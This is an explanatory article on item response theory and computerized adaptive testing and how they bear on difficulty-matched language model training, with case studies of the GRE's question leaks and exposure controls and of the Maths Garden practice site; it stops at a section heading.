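# Matching Training Prompts to a Model's Ability: What Adaptive Testing Shows About Alignment Training

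## Item response theory, adaptive testing and difficulty-matched training

In computerized adaptive testing (CAT), a computer chooses each exam question based on the answers so far. In difficulty-matched training, a newer practice, language model developers choose or alter training prompts so that the current model gets them right at a target rate, often half the time. Both practices start from the observation that questions everyone passes or everyone fails are of little use. A tester learns almost nothing from them because the results are predictable. A trainer can do little with them either, because training works by favouring a model's better attempts over its worse ones, and these attempts all score alike.

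Item response theory (IRT), which testers have had for more than half a century, is a set of statistical models that estimate the abilities of test-takers and the properties of questions together, from the pattern of passes and failures. Its vocabulary carries over to language models with few changes. An item is one question or training prompt that a test-taker or model passes or fails. Ability, written θ (theta), is the estimated position of a person or model on a hidden trait.

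The word "ability" is slightly misleading when the trait concerns safety, because a high θ then describes a tendency. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) applied IRT to 192 language models and eight safety benchmarks. Models pass most of these benchmarks by refusing harmful requests, but they pass OR-Bench-Hard by answering harmless requests that look harmful. A model that refuses too much can therefore score well on the refusal benchmarks and badly on OR-Bench-Hard.

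### From the Rasch model to guessing

The simplest model in IRT takes its name from the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch. It gives each test-taker one number, θ, and each item one number, its difficulty b. The chance P of a pass depends only on the gap between them:

P = σ(θ − b), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. When ability equals difficulty, the gap is zero and the chance of a pass is 50%, so an item's difficulty is the ability at which a test-taker passes it half the time. A test-taker whose ability is one unit above the item's difficulty passes 73% of the time. At two units above, the pass rate is 88%, and at two units below, it is 12%. Because ability θ and difficulty b are on the same scale, a tester can match people to items directly. *A Framework for the Development of Computerized Adaptive Tests* (Thompson and Weiss, 2011)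 gives this as the reason the vast majority of adaptive tests are based on IRT.

The Rasch model assumes that every item separates strong test-takers from weak ones equally sharply. The two-parameter logistic model (2PL) drops that assumption and gives each item a discrimination, a, as well as a difficulty:

P = σ(a(θ − b))

A test-taker whose ability is one unit above an item's difficulty has an 88% chance of passing it when a = 2, but only a 62% chance when a = 0.5. A failure is therefore weaker evidence of their ability when a is lower.

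Psychometricians, the statisticians of mental testing, have argued for decades over which model to prefer. Defenders of the Rasch model hold that good items should all have equal discrimination, because a tester can then estimate θ from just the number of passes on a set of items. Safety benchmarks for language models fall far short of this standard, which their writers were not trying to meet. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that discrimination varied roughly tenfold within each of their eight benchmarks, and statistical tests rejected the Rasch model on all eight. This matters because most training methods select prompts by pass rate alone, and two prompts that a model passes equally often can differ greatly in how strongly they relate to the trait.

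Multiple-choice questions bring a further complication, because someone with no idea of the answer can still pick it. The three-parameter model (3PL) adds a floor, c, below which the chance of a pass never falls:

P = c + (1 − c) σ(a(θ − b))

With four options c might be 0.25, although Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, note that it is often below the chance rate in practice. If c is 0.25, the chance of a pass at θ = b is 62.5%, so b now marks the point halfway between the floor and certainty instead of the point of even odds.

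Peh and colleagues also use the floor to account for copying from an AI assistant. In a work test that allows candidates an assistant, a candidate without the skill can paste in the task and submit the output. The floor is then the rate at which such submissions pass, and the designers can estimate it in advance by running the assistant alone. The formula treats guessing and copying alike, as passes from someone who lacks the trait. A similar problem arises in training when a program checks only the final answer and a model can reach it by chance. On safety benchmarks the floor appears to matter little. In Fonseca Rivera and colleagues' comparison of eight benchmarks, the guessing parameter improved the fit on one by a standard criterion (AIC) and on none by a stricter one (BIC).

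### How much one answer is worth

Item information measures how far a single response narrows the estimate of ability. In the two-parameter model it has a short formula:

I = a² P(1 − P)

The factor P(1 − P) is the variance of a pass-or-fail result. It peaks at 0.25 when the chance of a pass is 50% and shrinks towards zero as a pass or a failure becomes certain, so a very easy or very hard item gives a tester little information. Information from separate items adds up, and the standard error of the ability estimate (the typical size of its error) is roughly one divided by the square root of the total information.

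The table gives the value of four items for a test-taker with θ = 0, and the number of copies of each that a tester would need to reduce the standard error to 0.5.

| Discrimination a | Difficulty b | Chance of a pass | Information | Items for a standard error of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50% | 0.25 | 16 |
| 1 | 2 | 12% | 0.105 | 39 |
| 2 | 0 | 50% | 1.0 | 4 |
| 2 | 2 | 2% | 0.07 | 57 |

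Sixteen items worth 0.25 each give a total information of 4, so the standard error is 1/√4, or 0.5. A 95% interval around the estimate therefore still extends about one unit either way. After sixteen perfectly matched questions, the tester knows only that the person's chance of answering an item at b = 0 correctly is somewhere between 27% and 73%.

Doubling an item's discrimination quadruples the information it provides when its difficulty matches the test-taker's ability. But when both items are two units too hard, the more discriminating one provides less information than the other, 0.07 against 0.105. A tester whose difficulty estimates are wrong therefore loses the most information on the highly discriminating items, which had looked best.

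Items that are slightly too easy or too hard are still nearly as informative as perfectly matched ones, because the information curve is flat near its peak. *Computer Adaptive Tests (CAT), Item Selection, Standard Errors and Stopping Rules* (Linacre, 2006) gives the number of Rasch items needed for a standard error of 0.5 at different success rates: 16 items at 50%, 17 at 60%, 20 at 70%, 25 at 80% and 45 at 90%. Some test designers accept a longer test and aim for a success rate of 70% or 80%, since people find it unpleasant to fail half the items.

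A guessing floor also shifts the information peak. Peh and colleagues show that it multiplies an item's information by 1 − c/P. With c = 0.25 and a = 1, an item at the test-taker's own level provides 0.15 units of information, instead of the 0.25 it would provide without guessing. The most informative item is slightly easier, and the test-taker passes it about 68% of the time. The 50% target therefore applies to items that nobody can pass by luck, and is only a reasonable default for other items.

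### The adaptive loop

*Computerized Adaptive Testing* (Weiss and Şahin, 2024) describes the usual compromise in a fixed exam, which is to use items that the average candidate has about a 50% chance of answering correctly. Such an exam measures average candidates precisely, but its scores have almost no precision for candidates more than one standard deviation above or below the average, because nearly every item is too easy or too hard for them. An adaptive test in effect gives each person a separate exam, made up of items that they have about a 50% chance of answering correctly.

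Thompson and Weiss divide an adaptive test into five parts: a bank of items, a starting point, a rule for selecting items, a rule for scoring, and a rule for stopping. Developers have to build the bank first. They try the items out on real people and estimate each item's difficulty and discrimination from the responses, a step psychometricians call calibration. The three-parameter model needs an especially large sample, and Thompson and Weiss cite a recommendation of 500 to 1,000 people per item.

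The computer begins with an estimate of ability, commonly the population average, θ = 0. It selects the item with the most information at that estimate, observes the answer, updates the estimate, and either stops or selects another item. For example, suppose every item has a = 1 and the computer initially assumes that abilities follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The first item has b = 0, and the candidate passes it. The most probable value of θ rises from 0 to 0.40, so the computer next looks for an item with b near 0.40. The estimate drops to 0.07 if the candidate fails that item and rises to 0.74 if they pass. The changes in the estimate get smaller as the test goes on because the computer weighs each new answer against all the earlier ones.

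The bell curve matters most at the beginning. Without it, a candidate who had answered every item correctly so far would have no finite estimate, because the answers alone set no upper limit on ability. Many tests end when the standard error falls below a set value, so candidates answer different numbers of questions but are measured with about the same precision. A pass-fail examination can end sooner for candidates who are clearly above or below the pass mark. According to Linacre, an estimate more than 1.96 standard errors from the pass mark supports the decision with 95% confidence.

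Weiss and Şahin report that in many studies over half a century, adaptive tests have at least halved the number of items without losing precision. In one project they cite, an adaptive version of a 616-item psychiatric questionnaire on mood and anxiety used about 30 items and took 22 minutes instead of 115. Its scores had a correlation of 0.93 with those from the full questionnaire. Selecting items for efficiency also means that some are chosen far more often than others, so testing programmes add exposure controls that cap how often any one item appears.

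### How training updates a model

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a name that *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced, a program that checks each answer replaces the learned reward model. *DéjàQ* (2026) describes the common form, in which the reward is 1 or 0, depending on a known solution in mathematics or a suite of tests in programming, and a penalty discourages the model from moving too far from a reference copy of itself. Many developers pair this reward with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an algorithm from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). For each prompt, the model writes a group of complete responses, called rollouts. The pass rate, p, is the share of rollouts that earn the reward. GRPO calculates each rollout's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from the rollout's reward and dividing the difference by the group's standard deviation. The advantage sets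 the direction and size of the update, so the words of above-average rollouts become more probable and those of below-average rollouts become less probable. If four of eight rollouts are right, each of the four has an advantage of +1 and each of the others has −1. If only one is right, it has an advantage of +2.65 and each of the other seven has −0.38. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the rewards do not change the model.

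*Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (Bae, Hong and colleagues, 2025) bases a training method on the part of the opening observation that concerns trainers. The system generates 16 rollouts for each prompt, keeps the prompt only if its pass rate lies between two thresholds, such as 0.25 and 0.75, and continues drawing prompts until the batch is full. Average scores on five mathematics benchmarks rose by about 4 points for a 3-billion-parameter model and about 4.5 points for a 7-billion-parameter model. The experiments did not test refusals or values.

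Bae and colleagues justify the middle band with the variance p(1 − p), which is also the formula for the information of a Rasch item. GRPO complicates this argument somewhat because it divides by the standard deviation. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), this division gives extra weight to prompts whose rewards barely vary, and these can be the hardest prompts, where a rare success is a strong lesson. The lone correct rollout with an advantage of +2.65 is an example.

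Direct preference optimization (DPO) needs no rollouts during training and no separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from a fixed collection of preference pairs, each containing a prompt, the response a person preferred and the response that person rejected. They assume that the chance of preferring one response to another is σ(r₁ − r₂), where r₁ and r₂ are the responses' hidden rewards. This is the Rasch formula with the rival response's reward in place of the item's difficulty. DPO calculates each reward from the model itself, as r = β log(π/π_ref), where π is the response's probability under the current model, π_ref is its probability under a frozen reference copy, and β is a constant that controls how strongly training keeps the model close to that copy. Each update raises the probability of the preferred response and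 lowers that of the rejected one, with a weight of σ(r_rejected − r_preferred). At the start of training the model and its reference are usually identical, so both rewards are zero and every pair has a weight of 0.5. The weight falls to 0.12 when the preferred response's reward is higher by 2, and rises to 0.88 when the rejected response's reward is higher by 2.

DPO therefore treats difficulty differently from GRPO. A prompt that the model always fails drops out of a GRPO update, whereas DPO gives the most weight to the pair that the model orders most wrongly. The DPO loss reduces the weight of easy pairs, but it does not identify pairs that are too hard or mislabelled.

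### Measuring a trait and changing it

An adaptive test and a difficulty-matched GRPO run both repeatedly select an item near the current ability level, observe the result and make an update. The test updates only its estimate of ability, θ, which is supposed to stay fixed during the test. The GRPO update changes the model and therefore θ itself, which is the purpose of training.

Much of adaptive testing depends on the test-taker's ability, θ, staying constant. Sixteen answers add up to an information of 4 only if they all come from the same θ. Rollouts within one GRPO step meet that condition, since the algorithm in *DeepSeekMath* samples the whole group from a frozen copy of the model before it updates anything. Results from sixteen successive steps do not, because they come from sixteen slightly different models, and the oldest results describe an earlier version of the model than the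 one being trained now.

*DeepSeekMath* reports a small experiment on how much this can matter. It trained two versions of a 1.3-billion-parameter model on correct answers to mathematics questions. One version used answers sampled from the model before training, and the other used fresh answers sampled from the model as it changed. The two performed about equally well early on, when the models still resembled each other, but the version with fresh answers was clearly ahead later. The experiment tested outdated answers rather than outdated difficulty estimates, but a pass rate recorded before training also becomes outdated because the model changes.

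Testers also work hard to keep their items secret because, as Peh and colleagues put it, a circulating item "no longer measures what it did". Training, by contrast, deliberately shows the model the items, marks its answers, reinforces the passes, and often reuses the same items later. A rising pass rate on training prompts can mean that the model has more of the trait or that it has got used to those prompts, and the pass rate alone is not enough to tell which.

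The most immediate question in applying adaptive testing to training is drift, meaning how quickly difficulty estimates go wrong as the model changes and how much new measurement is needed to keep them usable. Another is overexposure, or how often a prompt can be reused before success on it stops reflecting the trait, as happens with a leaked exam question. Every formula above also assumes that each test-taker has a single θ, but Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that no single trait could summarize their safety benchmarks. A prompt at the right difficulty for one trait may therefore push another in the wrong direction.

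It remains unclear whether training improves the underlying trait or only performance on the prompts chosen to represent it. For skills, there is some encouraging evidence. *DeepSeekMath* drew its reinforcement learning questions only from material related to two English-language benchmarks, and scores rose on every other benchmark tested, including those in Chinese. But all of these benchmarks covered mathematics, where a correct method works in any language. A pass rate near 50% during training does not show whether a model that has learned to refuse one set of harmful requests will behave well in situations that nobody wrote a prompt for.

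## The computerized GRE: how an adaptive test overused its questions

The Educational Testing Service (ETS) had to redesign the adaptive Graduate Record Examination (GRE), a test for applicants to American graduate schools, because its questions were overexposed. *The Research Foundation for the GRE revised General Test* (Wendler and Bridgeman, 2014) dates the computer version to 1992 and the adaptive version to 1993. ETS gave the paper exam four times a year, with different questions each time. The adaptive exam ran almost every day, and its questions stayed in use for months.

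### From Kaplan's experiment to the 2011 revision

In the second half of 1994 Kaplan, the largest test preparation company in the United States, sent employees to take the adaptive GRE and remember what they could. The Los Angeles Times' *Electronic Grad School Test Challenged* (1994) reported that there were 20 of them, while Judge Motz counted 22 in the later lawsuit, *Educ. Testing Serv. v. Stanley H. Kaplan, Educ. Ctr., Ltd* (1997). Each took the test once. Kaplan wanted to imitate what a few friends could do by comparing notes, so it did not assign them particular questions to memorize. Together they recalled 70% to 80% of the questions.

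Kaplan took the results to ETS and said it had shown them to nobody else. Nancy Cole, the president of ETS, told reporters there was no evidence of compromised scores. She also pointed out that Kaplan had a commercial reason to want computer testing to fail, since it could teach large classes when the test was given on paper a few times a year. But she conceded, "We don't have an infinite supply of questions."

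Court papers later showed how few questions ETS had used. *ETS and Test Cheating*, an article by FairTest, a group that campaigns against standardized tests, draws on depositions by ETS officials. It reports that ETS used a single pool of questions from November 1993 to September 1994 and a second pool for the next three months. Kaplan's employees had brought back parts of about 200 questions. A year before the launch, two ETS test developers had warned in writing that a group might memorize parts of the pool and combine what they remembered. Cole acknowledged in her deposition that one or two people with good memories could have given a later candidate a substantial advantage.

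ETS suspended the computer test for the last week of December 1994 and promised to show each question to a smaller share of students. In January it cut computerized testing by 80%, according to *Princeton Review officials denounce policy, criticize computerized test* (Lee, 1995). ETS also sued Kaplan, which settled by paying $150,000 and agreeing to stop memorizing and reproducing ETS questions (Viadero, 1998).

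The adaptive GRE stayed in use, but a larger breach followed. In 2002, after a year-long investigation, ETS found websites in Chinese and Korean that listed past and current questions with answers. It withdrew the computer version in China, Hong Kong, Taiwan and South Korea from October 1 and offered only two paper sittings over the following months. CBS News' *Jig Is Up For GRE Cheaters* reported that the number of affected students was more than 55,000 a year. According to Wendler and Bridgeman, candidates in some regions then wrote their essays on a computer and took the verbal and quantitative parts on paper, at sittings held a few times a year.

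ETS then planned to abandon adaptive testing. The Times Higher Education's *Cheats force rejig of US test* (2005) described a linear exam, in which every candidate at a sitting answers the same questions. ETS would use each question only once, offer the exam on 29 fixed dates, and start it everywhere at the same moment so that nobody could pass answers across time zones. The exam would also grow from two and a half hours to more than four. ETS postponed the launch and then cancelled it because, as the magazine Diverse reported, it could not guarantee a place to every student who needed one. The new format would have stopped candidates from passing questions to later test-takers, but its few large sittings required more seats on each date than ETS could provide.

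In August 2011, ETS finally launched its revision, a compromise called a multistage test. The verbal and quantitative parts each had two scored sections of 20 questions. The first section had average difficulty, and the candidate's overall result on it determined how hard the second would be. ETS assembled the sections in advance, so the computer no longer picked questions one at a time. ETS also removed antonyms and analogies, which were short and easy to memorize, and this may have mattered as much for security as the new design did. In a chapter of Wendler and Bridgeman's volume, Tim Davey rates the security of multistage tests as medium, that of question-by-question adaptive tests as medium to high, and that of fixed exams that candidates take repeatedly as low.

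### Why the same questions kept coming up

An adaptive test that always selects the most informative item will overuse part of its pool even if nobody cheats. An item with a = 1 provides at most 0.25 units of information, and an item with a = 2 provides more than that for anyone whose ability is within 1.3 units of its difficulty. If abilities follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, an item with a = 2 and b = 0 is more informative for 81% of test-takers than any item with a = 1.

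A computer with no information about the candidates also gives them all the same first item, as Gu (2007) explains in *Designing Optimal Item Pools for Computerized Adaptive Tests with Exposure Controls*. The second item is one of two, depending on whether the candidate answered the first correctly. Later in the test, two people with the same estimated ability will probably get the same next item. Exams meant to be individual therefore overlap heavily, which was one of the two concerns Cole raised about Kaplan's results.

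In *CATs*, Wainer (2000), then at ETS, reviewed the first decade of large adaptive testing programmes. He reported that 15% to 20% of the items in a pool commonly account for more than half of the items that test-takers see. He compared this to Zipf's law, the observation that a few words account for much of any text while most words are rare.

A larger pool improves security less than one might expect, because the computer still selects the best items most often. Wainer (2000), in *Rescuing Computerized Testing by Breaking Zipf's Law*, found that with the exposure controls of the time, a pool had to grow exponentially for its security to rise linearly. If growing the pool from 500 items to 1,000 raises security by one step, the next step takes 2,000 items and the one after that 4,000. The cost of writing items rises in proportion to their number, so testers soon run out of money.

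Year-round testing and high stakes contributed to the leaks along with the selection rule. A fixed exam given every day would have leaked faster, since every candidate would have seen every question. ETS needed a large pool because it tested all year, and candidates had a reason to collect questions because graduate admission depended partly on their scores. Maximum-information selection made the pool in effective use much smaller than the full pool. Wainer concluded that adaptive tests suit purposes for which the test-taker also wants an accurate result, such as diagnosis and placement, and he thought they were a poor fit for entrance exams.

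### Capping how often an item appears

ETS had anticipated uneven use of the questions. To control it, Eignor, Steffen and colleagues (1993), in *Case Studies in Computer Adaptive Test Design Through Simulation*, designed the adaptive GRE with an extension of a method that Sympson and Hetter had devised in the 1980s. In the Sympson-Hetter method, each item has a probability K that the computer will administer it after selecting it. The computer draws a random number between 0 and 1 and administers the item if the number is no greater than K. Otherwise it sets the item aside for the rest of that person's test and tries the next most informative one.

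Gu describes how testers find K by simulation. In the first round, every item has K = 1, and the computer gives the test to a large sample of simulated people. Suppose the cap is 20% and the computer selects one item for 60% of them. The item's new K is 0.20/0.60, or one third. In a second round with 3,000 simulated people, the computer selects the item for 1,800 and administers it to about 600, or 20% of the total.

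The other 1,200 people now need a different item. Suppose the computer had been selecting the next item for 15% of people. Adding these 1,200, who are another 40%, raises that to 55%, so the item's K has to fall from 1 to 0.36. This sends more people to a third item, so testers repeat the simulation with the new values until the highest exposure rate settles just above the cap. They must keep K at 1 for enough items that every test can reach its full length.

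The method limits the use of popular items but does little to increase the use of neglected ones, since the computer cannot administer an item that it never selects. The values of K hold only for the simulated population, so testers have to run the simulations again if the item pool or the test-takers' abilities change. In *Improving Item-Exposure Control in Adaptive Testing*, van der Linden and Choi refine a later method that avoids these repeated simulations by updating the limits automatically while real people take the test.

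A question can also stay under a cap on overall use while being used heavily within one group. *A Review of Item Exposure Control Procedures for Enhancing Test Security* (Kelly, 1999) gives the example of a very hard question from a simulation by Stocking and Lewis. Only 20% of all simulated test-takers saw it, but nearly all of those with high ability did, so strong candidates who compared notes would have found it on almost all their tests.

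*A New Method of Controlling Item Exposure in Computerized Adaptive Testing* (Stocking and Lewis, 1995) addressed this problem by giving each item a separate K for each of several ability levels. If the computer selects a hard item for everyone at the top level and for 10% of people in the middle, a 20% cap sets the item's K to 0.2 at the top and leaves it at 1 in the middle. According to Kelly, ETS was using this procedure for the GRE by 1999, three years before the websites came to light.

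Neither version protects much against people who pool the questions they remember. If an item appears on 20% of tests, the chance that at least one of 20 people sees it is 99%. At 5%, the chance is still 64%. These figures assume that each person's test is drawn independently, but they may help explain why Kaplan needed so few employees. FairTest quotes an ETS test designer who had seen the problem before the launch and wrote that "[N]o amount of exposure control" could rule out an organized group. By 2002 the group was far larger. If 55,000 people a year take a test, an item that only 1% of them see still reaches 550 people.

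### Saving the best items for later

Another approach, called a-stratified selection, tries to use the neglected items. It groups items by how discriminating they are, starts with the less discriminating ones, and keeps the highly discriminating ones for the end. The computer's early estimates of ability are poor, and highly discriminating items lose the most from a bad match between difficulty and ability, so using them at the start wastes much of their value.

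Barrada, Mazuela and Olea (2006), in *Maximum information stratification method for controlling item exposure in computerized adaptive testing*, simulated the method with 250-item pools and 30-item tests. They sorted each pool by discrimination and divided it into five layers of 50 items. Each simulated person answered six items from the lowest layer, then six from the next, and so on. Within a layer, the computer chose the item whose difficulty was closest to the person's current estimated ability.

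The method works poorly when discriminating items also tend to be hard, as they often are in practice. The last layer then has too few easy items, so weaker candidates keep getting the same ones. A refinement first groups items of similar difficulty and then puts one item from each group into each layer, so that every layer covers the whole range of difficulty. In pools where discrimination and difficulty had a correlation of 0.5, this reduced Barrada and colleagues' measure of uneven use from 18.0 to 4.7. The typical error of the ability estimates also fell slightly, from 0.302 to 0.291.

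That comparison was between two stratified tests. A test with exposure controls is usually somewhat less precise than one that is free to use its best items at any time. Suppose a 20-item test consists entirely of perfectly matched items with a = 2. Its total information is 20 and its standard error is 0.22. If a cap forces the computer to replace half of them with matched items with a = 1, the information drops to 12.5 and the standard error rises to 0.28. The tester would need 30 more of the weaker items to make up the difference. Gu, Ling and Qu (2019), in *A Modified a-Stratified Method for Computerized Adaptive Testing*, note that stratification can also leave the most discriminating items underused, even at the end of the test. They draw more items from the upper layers, which recovers some of the lost precision.

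### A score that rises without the trait

In its 2002 investigation, ETS looked at score changes in 40 countries and found a significant rise only in the four places where it withdrew the test. The South China Morning Post's *Cheating puts end to computer version of exam* reported that average verbal scores there had risen by as much as 100 points, on a scale that then ran from 200 to 800.

Better English teaching could also raise verbal scores. ETS would not tell CBS News when the answers had appeared online or when it had noticed the increase, so outsiders could not check that the leak came first. A graduate adviser at the University of Texas said that every year someone arrived from China with a high verbal score and little or no English, but that is one person's impression. Even so, the leak is by far the most likely explanation, because it would be a strange coincidence for English to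 improve this much only where candidates could easily read websites listing the live questions.

Adaptive selection can make such a leak worse. Suppose a candidate of ability 0 takes a long adaptive test of Rasch items and already knows the answers to a quarter of them at every level of difficulty. The computer raises the difficulty until the candidate passes half the items. This happens when the candidate passes one third of the unfamiliar items, since 0.25 + 0.75 × 1/3 = 0.5. Someone of ability 0 passes a third of items at a difficulty of 0.69, so the estimated ability is 0.69 instead of 0. If the candidate knows 40% of the answers, the estimate is 1.61. If the candidate knows half or more, the difficulty keeps rising until the pool has no harder items. On a fixed exam of items at difficulty 0, knowing half the answers would raise the estimate only to 1.10.

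In the first two adaptive cases, the candidate passes 50% of the items, just as an honest candidate would, so the success rate does not reveal the leak. A training system that matched reused prompts to a model by stored difficulty estimates would have the same weakness. A system that measured the current pass rate on each prompt would at least drop the prompts the model had memorized completely, since the model would pass them every time.

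Familiarity with an item can also reflect real learning. In another study in Wendler and Bridgeman's volume, Morley, Bridgeman and Lawless gave test-takers quantitative questions that resembled ones they had already seen. Some had the same mathematical structure with different names or numbers, and people found these easier than other questions on the same topic. Others looked like the earlier question but required different mathematics, and people did worse on these after seeing the original. Changing only the names and numbers would therefore not have shown whether people understood the method or were following a remembered procedure. The lookalike questions were a better check because a person who recognized only the surface would apply the wrong procedure.

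## Maths Garden: adaptive practice for learners who improve

Maths Garden (Rekentuin in Dutch) is a website where primary school children practise arithmetic, launched in 2008 by psychologists at the University of Amsterdam. The children learn from the same problems that the system uses to measure them, so their ability is supposed to change as they practise, whereas a candidate's ability barely changes during a GRE sitting. *Computer adaptive practice of Maths ability using a new item response model* (Klinkenberg, Straatemeier and van der Maas, 2011) explains the site's method. Over ten months, 3,648 children solved more than 3.5 million problems, an average of nearly 1,000 each, and did about a third of them outside school hours.

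The designers also had no practical way to calibrate the items first. Maths Garden and its two sister sites for language had about 160,000 items by January 2024, according to *Psychometrics of an Elo-based large-scale online learning system* (Vermeiren, Kruis and colleagues, 2025). Testing each item on just 200 children would take 32 million answers. Maths Garden instead estimates the difficulty of its items while children practise.

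### One answer, two updates

The method comes from chess. In the rating system that Árpád Élő devised in the mid-twentieth century, a player gains points for a win and loses them for a defeat, and a surprising result moves more points than an expected one. Klinkenberg and colleagues treated each answer as a match between a child and an item:

θ_new = θ_old + K(S − E)

b_new = b_old − K(S − E)

S is the score, which in the simplest version is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. E is the score the Rasch model predicts from the current ratings, and K sets the step size.

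Suppose K = 0.3, the child has θ = 0 and the item has b = −1.1, so E is 0.75. A correct answer raises the child's rating by 0.3 × 0.25, or 0.075, and lowers the item's difficulty to −1.175. A wrong answer lowers the child's rating by 0.225 and raises the item's difficulty to −0.875. One wrong answer cancels three correct ones, so a child who answers three quarters of such items correctly stays at about the same rating.

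A child who has improved passes more often than predicted, and the rating lags behind. If this child's true ability jumps to 1, each answer at first adds only about 0.04 points on average. Even with accurate item ratings, closing half the gap takes around 15 answers. A larger K shortens the lag but makes the ratings of steady children less stable. In the original version, K increased with uncertainty about a child's rating. This uncertainty fell to zero after 40 answers and returned to its maximum after 30 days without play, regardless of the answers. The designers later made K depend on the answers, so it now grows when a child keeps scoring above or below expectation.

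In the thesis *Math Garden*, Straatemeier (2014) found that a few features of the addition, subtraction and multiplication problems explained much of the variation in the resulting difficulty ratings.

### Scoring speed as well as accuracy

Maths Garden also takes speed into account. On an item with a 20-second limit, the screen displays 20 coins, and one disappears each second. Under the original rule, a child who answered correctly won the remaining coins, and a child who answered wrongly lost the same number. If x is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and t is the fraction of the time limit that the child used, the score was:

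S = (2x − 1)(1 − t)

After 8 seconds, a correct answer scored 0.6 and a wrong one scored −0.6. For a child with a 75% chance of success, the expected score is 0.34. With K = 0.3, the correct answer would raise the child's rating by 0.08 and the wrong one would lower it by 0.28. A correct answer after more than about 13 seconds would also lower the rating, because it would score less than 0.34.

The designers penalized quick mistakes heavily to discourage guessing, but schools complained that children hated losing so many coins. In 2019 the designers introduced a fixed penalty, usually a tenth of the maximum reward, so a wrong answer after 8 seconds now costs 2 coins instead of 12. Vermeiren and colleagues compared a million answers to addition problems under each rule and found no sign that children had started to guess faster. The two sets of answers came from different periods, so this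 is weaker evidence than a randomized trial.

### Why the target is 75%

Vermeiren and colleagues consider the 50% success rate of adaptive tests too low to keep children motivated. Maths Garden sets the rate at 75% by default, and children can choose 60% or 90% instead. Under the original scoring rule, the system found the ten items closest to the target difficulty and chose the least played of them. This probably spread use across the item bank more evenly than the GRE's early selection rule did.

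If only right and wrong answers count, reaching a standard error of 0.5 takes 22 answers at a 75% success rate, instead of 16 at 50%. Using response times as well can make up for this. Under the statistical model behind the original scoring rule, accuracy and time together provide about 0.27 units of information per answer at a 75% success rate, slightly more than the 0.25 that accuracy alone provides at 50%. The real gain from response times was probably smaller, because the model fitted wrong answers badly. It predicted that children would take longer over their mistakes on items that were easy for them, but they were faster.

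Easier items also make Elo ratings settle more slowly. *Keeping Elo alive* (Bolsinova, Gergely and Brinkhuis, 2025) reports simulations with known item difficulties in which raising the target success rate from 70% to 90% increased the number of answers required by roughly 50%. A larger K could restore the speed but would make the ratings noisier.

### Success rates and persistence

In *Three Strikes and Who is Out?*, Johansson, Savi and colleagues (2026) studied more than 200,000 pupils on the same platform and found that successive errors strongly increased the chance of leaving a ten-item game early. Some children hardly reacted, while others were very sensitive. They also cite earlier work by ten Broeke and colleagues that found the effect to be causal. If answers were independent, the chance of getting any given three in a row wrong would be 6.4% at a 60% success rate, 1.6% at 75% and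 0.1% at 90%.

*The influence of experiencing success in math on math anxiety* (Jansen, Louwerse and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment with 207 children, divided between a control group and three groups that practised for six weeks at preset success rates of 60%, 75% or 90%. Children with higher success rates attempted more problems. *Self-adapting the success rate when practicing math* (Jansen, Hofman and colleagues, 2016) found, in an experiment with 192 children, that letting children choose their own success rate did not increase how much they practised or improve their skill or confidence.

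A much larger trial, on a Czech website for learning geography, had a more mixed result. Papoušek, Stanislav and Pelánek (2016), in *Evaluation of the Impact of Question Difficulty on Engagement and Learning*, randomly assigned about 37,000 users to target error rates of 5%, 20%, 35% or 50%. In the easiest group, 89% of users answered at least ten questions, compared with 81% in the hardest. By 100 questions this difference had disappeared, and about 26% of each group remained. Users with the hardest questions were slightly more likely to come back after ten hours or more, at 16.8% against 15.2%.

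Papoušek and Pelánek (2015) had earlier asked users of the same site what they thought of the difficulty (*Impact of Adaptive Educational System Behaviour on Student Motivation*). Users were most satisfied when they got about 65% of questions right, or about 75% if they were using the site at school.

### Success rates and learning

In the six-week arithmetic experiment, test scores improved only in the groups that used the program, and most in the group with the highest success rate. That group also attempted the most problems, so the result does not show that an easy problem teaches more than a hard one. Jansen and colleagues suggest that success led to more practice, which improved performance. Reduced anxiety is an unlikely explanation, because anxiety fell equally in all groups, including the control group.

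To measure learning separately from the difficulty of practice, the geography trial made every tenth question a reference question, chosen at random regardless of the user's group. On these questions, users with a 5% target error rate improved most slowly, and the other three groups differed little. Some of the gap may reflect which users kept practising, since on the map of Europe those who persisted with the easiest questions had known less at the start. The actual error rates of the three harder groups became similar after about 40 questions, so the trial only weakly tested the differences between them.

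Papoušek and colleagues suggest that the two experiments disagree because arithmetic involves procedures and geography involves facts. The amount of practice seems at least as important. Neither experiment identifies a success rate at which people learn the most from a given number of questions.

### How item selection distorts the ratings

An Elo update takes from the item's rating the points it adds to the child's, so item ratings fall as children learn. In one game, the average item rating fell from 5 to −4 in two years, and this drift made one child appear to be getting worse. The designers fixed this with paired updates. The system now changes item ratings only when a child does better than expected on one item and worse than expected on the next, or the reverse, within one session. It then raises one item's rating and lowers the other's by the same amount. Only about 35% of answers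 lead to an update, but the average item rating stays fixed.

Adaptive selection causes a different problem by spreading the ratings further and further apart. Every item rating contains some error. When the system selects a hard item for a strong child, it tends to pick one whose rating is too high, because that item looks harder than it is. The child passes such items more often than predicted and gains points without having improved. Hard items also tend to go to children whose ratings are too high. These children fail more often than predicted, which raises the items' ratings further. The opposite happens to weak children and easy items.

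Bolsinova and colleagues isolated the cause of the spreading ratings by simulating 1,000 students and 200 items whose true abilities and difficulties never changed. The ratings settled when the system chose items at random or kept their difficulties fixed at the true values. They kept spreading only when the system both chose items adaptively and updated their difficulties. The spreading stopped when the system chose items by the true values instead of the ratings, so the cause was matching on ratings that contained errors. The effect was strongest with a target success rate of 50% and a large K.

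In real Maths Garden data the distortion is modest, an increase of about 3% in the standard deviation over four years. It doesn't change the ranking of children and items, so the system can still choose suitable items. It mainly makes ratings from different years harder to compare.

### The Urnings correction

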